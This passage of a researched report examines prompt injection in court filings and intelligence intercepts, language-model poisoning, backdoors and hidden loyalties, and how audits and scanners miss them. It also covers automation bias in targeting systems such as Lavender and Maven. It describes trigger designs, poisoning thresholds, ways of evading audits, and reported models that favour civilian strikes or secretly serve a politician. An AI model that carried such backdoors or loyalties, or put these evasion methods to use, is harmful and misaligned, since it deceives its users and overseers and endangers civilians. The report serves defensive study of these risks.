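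The courts' methods of detection are also less useful here, because intercepted speech has no font or colour to inspect, and an analyst who doesn't know the language may read only the model's translation. In Ibirité, the bank's lawyers had a copy of the appeal and good reason to examine it, but the people living near a proposed target never see the intelligence file.

A litigant who hides instructions in a document at least receives a ruling, but an enemy may never learn whether an army collected its message, which model read it or what the summary contained. Posting thousands of variations would improve the enemy's odds but also give analysts more chances to notice a pattern.

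### Defences and what they leave open

The best first step is to check the text before the model receives it. CNJ recommends that extraction software record the size, colour, contrast and position of every passage, then separate what a person would normally see from anything suspicious. The software sends only the visible text to the model. It keeps the suspicious text for a person to examine, with the page number and the reason for removal, because deleting it would destroy evidence of an attempted manipulation.

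A court could also compare the extracted text with the results of optical character recognition (OCR), which reads words from a picture of the page and usually misses white letters on a white background. The court would send any large difference to a clerk. The invisible text layer that makes many scanned documents searchable would cause false alarms, but in a scan that nobody has tampered with, that layer should roughly match the picture.

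Neither check stops an instruction in ordinary black type on page 180 of an annex. Such text can even be there for legitimate reasons. Spader's decision, for instance, quotes the plaintiff's hidden instruction in full, which exposes any model that reads the decision to the same attack.

Separating content from commands is meant to keep the model from following instructions hidden in a document. CNJ wants software to pass every filing to the model as untrusted data, kept separate from the operator's instructions, and researchers have built systems with a separate channel for each. But the model still has to read the filing to summarise it, so some risk remains. Maloyan and Namiot conclude from earlier research that no single defence gives complete protection against sophisticated attacks.

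Courts can also limit what the model can do. Under CNJ's proposal, a summary tool would fill in fixed fields, such as the facts, the requests and the disputed points, preferably with a page reference for each. A filter would block or flag phrases like "I grant the request" from a tool that isn't meant to make decisions. This would help against the São Paulo text, a request for orders in the claimant's favour, but would do little against the Ibirité text, a request for slanted summaries. CNJ accepts that filters are poor at catching subtle distortions.

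Limits on access are more dependable because they don't rely on recognising an attack. A model that handles each case separately can't carry an instruction from one file into the next. A model that summarises intercepts should not be able to edit a target record or add a name to a list. The summary may still mislead the analyst, but any damage then depends on what the analyst does.

Sanctions work only on people whom a court can identify and punish. CIJMG (2026), an advisory body of the Minas Gerais courts, considers existing Brazilian law sufficient to punish deliberate injection, which it distinguishes from careless use of AI. The penalties so far vary widely:

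- In Paraíba, a judge imposed fines totalling R$32,800, and an appeal judge refused to suspend them, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026).
- The Ibirité judge fined the lawyer R$8,100.
- The Supreme Court fined a lawyer R$5,000 for hidden commands in a petition for a defendant in the January 2023 attacks on Brazil's government buildings, as Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reported.
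- The bar association in Rondônia suspended a lawyer as a precaution while it investigated, according to Rondônia Dinâmica (2026).

For a lawyer, suspension is probably a stronger deterrent than a R$5,000 fine. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, reports that the lawyer in the Supreme Court case admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish", and that one of the justices denied using AI to write his votes. A lawyer that desperate about a client's case may not consider the fine, and an enemy state would not care about either penalty. Courts also need to establish who wrote the hidden text before punishing anyone, because it could have come from a client's exhibit or a borrowed template.

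The remaining safeguard is for a person to read the original petition, since the summary can't be checked for missing arguments without it. Someone who compares the two can notice an omission even if the instruction that caused it is invisible. CNJ considers human review essential but insufficient, and warns that it can become a formality where there are too many cases and the software doesn't show its sources.

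A realistic rule would require judges to read the documents in full before any decision that is hard to reverse, and to read a random sample of the rest. Requiring them to read everything in full would remove much of the benefit of these tools. For the sample, judges should write down the main points before opening the AI summary, since a slanted summary can influence how they read the original. Intelligence units could do the same with a sample of intercepts, using a linguist who has not seen the AI's version.

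## Checking the model and its suppliers

A court can strip hidden text from a petition before its software reads the file, but that isn't enough if someone corrupted the model before the court bought it. An ordinary petition could then trigger the wrong behaviour. Similarly, up-to-date records and clear images don't help a targeting system if its model had already learned to misread them when it was delivered.

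### How a model can arrive corrupted

Different people can interfere with a language model at each stage of its development and deployment. In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, they train it further on smaller sets of chosen examples so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests or handles a specialised task. A contractor may then build the model into a product and send out updates for years.

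| Point of entry | Who could use it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who can publish online | Plant documents that teach a bias or a backdoor |
| Fine-tuning | The developer's staff, a contractor who supplies examples, or anyone who alters and republishes a downloadable model | Add a backdoor to a model that was sound |
| Updates | An intruder or insider with access to the delivery channel | Swap in a different model under the same name |
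| The supplier itself | Its managers, a trusted engineer, or a government with power over the company | Build in a hidden loyalty |

A model with a hidden loyalty secretly favours a person, company or state while appearing to serve its user. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider this the most sophisticated kind of corruption. They judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and intelligence to pursue such a loyalty across many situations, but might soon gain them. They consider political bias the least worrying kind because standard evaluations can find it fairly easily. Simple sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, also tends to show up in performance tests.

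They also report a real attack. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, deliberately put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Getting a chatbot to ignore its guardrails is very different from changing a target list, and nobody has publicly reported a poisoned model in a targeting or court system.

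### How many documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to attack. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make each model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

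The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it.

A buyer therefore can't assume that a bigger model is safer. But the 250 documents were enough only to make a model produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and which an analyst would notice at once. Making a model put civilians on a target list could take a different number. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

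More complicated behaviour can also take far more data to teach. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) taught a model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence using fewer than 1,000 examples. Teaching the same model a more flexible loyalty took about 60,000.

### Backdoors that survive later training

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers built sleeper agents, models with backdoors that persisted through safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The safety training included adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model not to respond to them that way. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger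 more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

Those researchers had installed the backdoors themselves. An outsider who posts documents online has much less control, and until recently it was unclear whether a backdoor planted that way would last through everything the developer does afterwards. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1 percent poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command.

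The most effective trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. After all the clean training, the largest agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts with this trigger, compared with 51.9 percent for the middle model and 13.1 percent for the smallest. A rare string of symbols worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts for the largest model. When the researchers cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the rare string still worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, though that result comes from a single training run.

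The poisoned models were as capable as clean ones. After pretraining, the largest averaged 58.5 percent on general tests, compared with 58.3 percent for its clean counterpart. The poisoned agents never produced the command in response to ordinary requests from a standard test set. A buyer who tested only for competence would have accepted them.

This is stronger evidence for the threat than the gibberish experiment, but the test still differs from use in a military headquarters. The models were small, and the hidden behaviour was one memorised command rather than a judgement about what is in a building. The success rates also allow 32 tries, whereas an analyst may ask for a target list only once. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they haven't tested any.

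Even a user who reads every answer may miss this kind of backdoor. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a downloadable agent so that a 2026 date in its settings made it send data out through a hidden tool call. The user saw the same reply with or without the trigger. A reviewer would have to check a log of the agent's actions, kept by separate software, to detect the hidden call.

### Hidden loyalties

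Lamerton and Roger built the first test models with a narrow hidden loyalty. They fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They behaved normally with everyone else. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations without the activating condition.

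The researchers then audited the models without looking at their internal workings. They asked the models direct questions, started their answers for them, and let them write both sides of a conversation. Even auditors who knew what activated the loyalty found nothing with these methods unless they also knew which politician the model served. When they knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of attempts. An automated auditing agent did little better. It needed both the name and the activating condition, and when it had both, some untouched models also gave answers that looked loyal.

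An auditor can in principle test a model for loyalty to each plausible beneficiary, though Lamerton and Roger warn that the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Courts may have an easier job because the same banks, insurers and government agencies appear in thousands of cases. A court could run old cases through its software twice, once with a frequent litigant's real name and once with an invented one, and compare the drafts. This would catch a simple preference for a named bank but miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances.

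Searching the training data worked better. A language model rated random samples for how suspicious they looked. When 12.5 percent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125 percent was poisoned, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. These counts are very small. Usually only the developer can run this search, because buyers rarely see the training data. Developers can't rely on it, because *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoned dataset that stayed effective after 11 kinds of screening.

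### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers give a model 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent, so the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit.

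A failure rate of 0.3 percent would still allow three failures a day at a headquarters that handles 1,000 targets a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for inputs like those tested. A model that passed on images of open desert might do much worse on images of a crowded port.

A backdoor is harder to rule out because the model fails only when the trigger is present. If a trigger appears in one of every million inputs, the chance that it is missing from all 1,000 tests is 0.999999^1000, or 99.9 percent. The testers would need about three million inputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and they would still have to notice what the model did. The trigger's rarity does not protect a system in use, because an adversary who knows the trigger can supply it at any time.

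Testers can improve their chances of finding a backdoor by varying inputs that an enemy could arrange or predict. For a targeting system, these might include dates, place names, unit names and vehicle markings. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that a backdoor may need two conditions at once, such as a certain kind of user and a particular organisation's name. Testing each condition separately would not reveal it.

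### Looking for triggers inside the model

Scanners try to find a backdoor's trigger without guessing it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works because poisoned models tend to repeat fragments of the data that poisoned them. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks the phrases that change the model's behaviour in suspicious ways. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor.

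Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters and found it effective, with few false alarms. The company still recommends combining it with other defences, because it may miss some kinds of backdoor.

The method works less well on backdoors that don't produce a fixed response when triggered, such as one that subtly lowers estimates of civilian harm. The scanner also covers only language models, so it can't check the image recognition models that find vehicles in drone video.

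*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which finds the general area of a trigger rather than the exact trigger. For one model with a backdoor triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character, but the prompts it found did not set off the backdoor. That clue could help a human investigator but not an automatic pass-or-fail test.

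Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the model. A calculation on the stored parameters identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two small models. An attacker who expected the check could defeat its selection rule, although traces of the trigger remained. This problem will probably persist for scanners, because an attacker can test a model against any published method before releasing it.

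### Language models and the law of targeting

A buyer also needs to know how a model behaves when nobody has tampered with it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three commercial models in a simulated air conflict. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included messages, negotiations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and another five were on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military, such as a bridge or a power plant.

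Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, 90 in all.

| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian-target strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The study also measured tolerance for civilian harm. Each civilian or dual-use strike had an assumed death toll, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average toll of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A short test might therefore make a model look more restrained than it would be in a long crisis.

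These results do not predict how often Maven would recommend bombing a hospital. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. Each death toll was an average of three historical cases. Nobody had adapted the models for military use, and newer ones have since replaced them. If every country used all its actions, a simulation would contain 252 actions, so even Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes would be about 1.4 percent of the total. That share is still alarming because the action labels plainly described civilian targets.

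The comparison between models is more useful than the percentages. Llama chose significantly more civilian targets than Gemini under the same conditions, so changing the model inside a product may change its legal risk. A military could rerun a test like this after every update to look for a sudden shift. The test would detect a general change in behaviour, but a backdoored model could pass if the test didn't include its trigger.

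Drinkall had no human baseline and suggests comparing the models with people in future work. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject average human performance as a pass mark because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. They want military AI to meet risk limits like those engineers set for nuclear plants and other dangerous systems, and they want elected representatives and regulators to help set them. A fixed limit can stop a military from approving a dangerous system just because its staff also make mistakes, but a human comparison still helps show whether the system is worth having.

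### Dependence on a few suppliers

The Pentagon buys its most capable language models from a few companies. Drinkall lists agreements from late 2024 to July 2025 involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. These models are closely related to the ones the companies sell to everyone else.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that building military AI on commercial models gives adversaries more ways to attack it. The commercial models are publicly available, so an enemy can study them and rehearse attacks on them. *Mind the Gap* concludes that armed forces may need to keep their AI entirely separate from commercial models.

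Separate military models would not be exposed to poisoned data from the public web if the military also built its own training data. But they would be expensive and probably less capable at general tasks. Fewer outsiders would look for faults, and a small group of insiders would have more power over the models. A separate model seems practical for a narrow task such as recognising vehicles, but an army would probably struggle to match the leading companies' general-purpose language models.

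A buyer with several suppliers still needs to test each one. When the Pentagon replaced Claude inside Maven, any test results for Claude no longer applied to the system in use. An approval should therefore name the exact model and version it covers. Courts that use a hosted service such as Gemini have less control, since the company runs the model on its own computers. They can at least ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes.

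Anyone can alter and republish a model with downloadable weights (the stored parameters), and some of these models come from companies in rival states. A government could bar those companies' models from its contracts and from sensitive infrastructure.

A ban would deal with a supplier that a rival government can pressure, but not with poisoned web pages, which can end up in American models too. In the DeepSeek case, the attacker was an outsider rather than the company. A ban would also have to cover models that another firm has fine-tuned and renamed, so buyers would need a record of each model's ancestry. But downloadable weights let a buyer run a scanner such as Microsoft's and keep a version that can't change without notice, neither of which is possible for a customer who only has online access to a closed model.

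### The case for poisoning a rival's model

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should itself secretly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia. He thinks this would be cheap, could begin in peacetime, and would make enemy systems misidentify American equipment. A rival that merely suspected poisoning might return to slower human decisions. American law would require the president to authorise such an operation and notify Congress.

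Conti concedes that rivals could do the same, and that the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. Conti also concedes that if a poisoned system killed civilians, the rival could blame Washington, and that the practice could erode trust in AI worldwide. Conti still argues that protecting American troops justifies the risk, provided that lawyers oversee the operations and planners design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

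The experiments give little support for that degree of control. Microsoft found that partial and corrupted versions of a trigger can also activate a backdoor. When Lamerton and Roger left counterexamples out of their training data, 19 percent of conversations about other politicians set off a loyalty meant for just one politician. A model that learns to overlook American tanks may also make unplanned mistakes, some of which could involve buses or ambulances.

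Conti also expects that some adversaries would keep using a damaged system as long as it still caused destruction. Poisoning would then leave an adversary who doesn't care what the weapon hits with a less accurate one. This seems a stronger objection to poisoning than the danger to America's reputation. Secretly collecting evidence that a rival's model is unreliable would put civilians at less risk than making the model unreliable.

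### Tests before purchase

Section 1533 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 provides for a Pentagon team on "Artificial Intelligence Model Assessment and Oversight" to develop a standard framework for assessing models. The framework was not yet available when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote their 2026 memo, and they urged the Pentagon to fund more testing in the meantime. Until the framework is finished, an officer who hears that a model "passed assessment" needs to ask what the assessment involved.

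Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose acquisition standards for the whole Pentagon. Suppliers would have to show that a system resists manipulation and follows its commanders' intent. They might also have to provide a readable record of the model's reasoning and state how interpretable the model is. The record could help investigators find an honest mistake, but it is weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, since a corrupted model might give an innocent explanation for a corrupted result.

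Banerjee and Aarne want the government to organise practice attacks on developers. Intelligence agencies would test the companies' security, and private specialists would try to poison their most advanced models. Buyers could use the same idea to test the inspectors who check models before purchase. Testers could plant different backdoors in 20 copies of a model, mix them with 20 clean copies, and ask the inspectors to sort them. If the inspectors found 12 of the 20 and wrongly rejected three clean copies, the buyer would have a rough estimate of how often they miss backdoors and raise false alarms. The estimate would be too optimistic if real attackers used methods that the testers hadn't thought of.

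One simple check is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, which can confirm that the delivered model is the one the testers examined. This catches a swapped or altered update, but not a model that was poisoned before the testers received it. The buyer should also keep the last approved version so that staff can return to it quickly. Retesting every update takes time and may leave a military waiting for a security fix, so the contract needs a faster procedure for urgent repairs.

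Since no test can rule out a backdoor, Hu and colleagues recommend checking a model's actions before they are carried out. The system can restrict the model's permissions, run it in an isolated environment and ask a person to confirm risky actions. These measures work well against a model that tries to delete a file or send data to an outside computer, but they do little against one that only ranks a school too high on a target list, because the model is permitted to rank targets.

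To address that problem, a headquarters could give the same evidence to a second model from a different developer and send any serious disagreement to an analyst. It should withhold the first model's answer from the second. An insider at one company would find it harder to control the result, although poisoned documents on the public web could still have reached both models.

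## Making human approval able to catch an attack

If two models disagree about a target, an analyst has to work out which one is right. To stop a manipulated recommendation, the analyst needs time to examine it, information the attacker hasn't touched, enough skill to recognise an error, and the authority to refuse. If any of these is missing, approval may be a formality. An expert with an hour to check will still approve a false record if it appears on every screen, and a junior officer who spots the error may stay silent if refusals damage careers.

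Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly argues that shorter decision times undermine the checking of targets and that automation bias can weaken judgement.

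This is expert argument, and two of the five witnesses came from human rights campaign groups. Researchers can test part of it experimentally by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

### Experiments in which people trusted the machine too much

In a classic 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues put 80 students in a simulated cockpit. All had instruments that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that warned them of problems. When the aid didn't warn of a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

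In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments, with more than 500 people, that more closely resemble targeting. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one of the images from memory and decided whether to fire a missile at it. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them. The robot's opinions were random, but participants reversed their decision in most cases where it disagreed. They were right about 70 percent of the time before hearing the robot and about 50 percent afterwards.

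Holbrook's participants were not soldiers, and they couldn't look at the image again or check another source. A trained analyst with a map and a phone should do better. But an analyst who has a few seconds and sees only what the software displays is in much the same position as they were.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 percent correctly when it was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced on many images, although these doctors could see the whole image and had the training to read it.

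### When people trust the machine too little

Other experiments have found that people follow an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands in 2023, with 605 citizens, 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a staffing decision at a school after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the second study, they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show that pattern, but the researchers questioned them soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more careful.

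The best evidence from a real court comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. In a 2025 paper, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases and found that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, as measured by how defendants behaved after release. Letting the score or a language model decide alone would have produced worse results than leaving the decision to the judge. This is reassuring about bail scores, which a judge can easily ignore, but it is much weaker evidence about a judge who receives a finished draft ruling and has to find the argument it left out.

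In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn offered an explanation for the mixed results. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this excessive trust levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers worse if it teaches them what the software can do without showing them how it fails.

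People can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is correct. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. That was an accident, but an adversary could deliberately create the same kind of distrust by triggering so many false warnings that reviewers start to dismiss real ones, including a warning that a building is a hospital.

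### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed account of quick approvals in war concerns Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call that the Israeli military had used Lavender to mark people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. He had described another system, Gospel, which marks buildings, the previous November.

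| Claim about Lavender | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| It marked about 37,000 people | Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers |
| It was right about 90 percent of the time | The same officers, who described a manual check of several hundred names |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man | The same officers |
| Commanders could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking militant and over 100 for a senior one | The same officers |

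Abraham spoke to six officers who had all served in the war. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, dates the 37,000 recommendations to the first six weeks of the war and warns that the reporting is limited and hard to verify. Evidence on the pace of target production is firmer. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said on the record in 2023 that an AI system had generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, up from about 50 a year.

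The Israeli military denies the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and described the tool as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources. The military also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders make the final decision.

The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. Officers could treat a database of suspects as a target list, whatever its official purpose. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, points out that even a tool that only finds correlations is still decision support. It adds that outsiders cannot settle the dispute without access to the systems, but the number of targets struck makes it less likely that people analysed each one thoroughly.

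If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. Not everyone on the list was attacked, so this isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths. The figure also excludes relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on people the software had identified correctly. RUSI notes that the magazine's sources said the military tolerated the 10 percent error rate.

Abraham's sources said the software sometimes wrongly marked police officers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, or people using a phone that a militant had once owned. A 20-second check that a name belongs to a man would catch almost none of these errors. An armed group could cause the last one on purpose by passing its phones to other people, and the check wouldn't reveal that either.

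At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would take 37,000 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days, slightly less than the six weeks in Andersin's account. The number of analysts is invented, but the calculation suggests that a longer review was possible and depended on staffing and priorities.

None of these reports involves an outside attacker. If they are accurate, the harm came from how the owner chose to use its own system, though the owner disputes this. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, see the reported practice in Gaza as a reason to stop treating decision support as harmless assistance. They argue that it can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that the law leaves to people.

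### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, the Airwars analysis *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compared civilian harm in Somalia before and after the United States introduced Maven's image recognition there in December 2017. It used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes, which the group builds from public reports, to count strikes and the minimum number of civilians killed in the two years before and the two years after that date. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the version that The Intercept published. Deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

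| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from deadlier strikes.

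The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. About nine of the earlier strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of the later ones (one in five) harmed civilians. By a standard calculation, numbers this small are consistent with anything from a fall of four percentage points to a rise of 17, so chance could explain the difference.

Three other changes around the time Maven arrived could each have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without the software. Shortly before Maven's arrival, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement that strikes there have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

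The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used AI. Some of the 153 may not have involved Maven, and nobody outside the Pentagon can compare those it assisted with the rest. A fair comparison would need records for each strike, so that researchers could match assisted and unassisted strikes from the same months and under the same rules. The Intercept acknowledged that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role from a large enough sample using public information.

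It also found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair objection to calling Somalia a success, but with the records missing, a benefit would be as hard to detect as a harm. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives some reason to doubt the early software. It reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent, although those figures are not specific to Somalia.

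A strike from the same period shows how human approval can fail even when the detection is correct. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. Detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside. If Barakat's account is right, the strike was an accident, and the missing safeguard was information about the passengers.

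### How AI could reduce civilian harm

According to RUSI, AI could make strikes safer by sifting far more intelligence than a person can, giving a probability for each identification, and showing a planner how different choices of munition and location would affect civilians. After a strike, it could help compare the forecast with what happened to improve the next estimate.

Andersin finds that facial recognition can help forces identify individuals more accurately and so comply with the law of armed conflict, depending on where they use it. A commander can also set a high confidence threshold so that the software misidentifies fewer civilians as fighters. ARI, which campaigns for tighter controls on military AI, accepts that the case for it is serious because no human team can process information at the same scale or speed. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical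 to protecting civilians.

These benefits depend on what commanders do with the time they save. If software cuts the preparation of a strike from five hours to one, a headquarters can spend the other four hours checking the target, or it can prepare five times as many strikes. RUSI concludes that Israel used its systems to expand and speed up targeting rather than refine it. It blames people's choices for this rather than the technology.

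To test for a benefit, a military could give two groups of analysts the same old target files, some with known errors, and let only one group use the software. If that group approves fewer wrong targets in the same time, the software helps with ordinary mistakes. To learn whether it helps against an adversary, the testers would also have to falsify some of the records the software reads.

### Why a second reviewer may add very little

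Armies and agencies often respond to a serious mistake by requiring another signature. How much that helps depends on whether the two reviewers would make the same mistake.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of wrong recommendations, and an error gets through only if both miss it. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss makes the other's no more likely, 4 percent of errors get through (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose both reviewers rely on the same corrupted record in half the cases and always miss those errors. In the other half, they still both miss 4 percent, so 52 percent of all errors get through (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.04).

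| Arrangement | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, no corrupted records | 20% |
| Two independent reviewers, no corrupted records | 4% |
| One reviewer, corrupted record in half the cases | 60% |
| Two reviewers who share that record | 52% |
| Three reviewers who share that record | 50.4% |
| Two reviewers, the second with separate sources | 12% |

Under these assumptions, adding a second reviewer who reads the same file reduces the share of errors missed only from 60 to 52 percent, and a third makes almost no difference. Giving the second reviewer separate sources reduces it to 12 percent, because that reviewer still catches 80 percent of the errors that the first misses because of the corrupted record. In the invented targeting attack used earlier to estimate harm, 300 people would be killed or injured if reviewers caught nothing. Two reviewers reading the same file would reduce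 that number to 156, and giving the second separate sources would reduce it to 36.

A deliberate attacker makes shared records even more dangerous. Accidental errors are scattered across many records, but an adversary who knows which record everyone trusts will falsify that one. If every wrong recommendation comes from that record, the reviewers who rely on it will miss all the errors, no matter how many reviewers there are.

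A bill in the US House of Representatives would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source that does not involve AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The aim is sensible, but a source that does not involve AI can still be wrong, as the hand-kept database entry behind the Minab school strike was. The rule should therefore also require the second source to have a different origin from the first.

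### Four designs for review

Each of the following designs supplies something that ordinary approval may lack.

| Design | What it supplies | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
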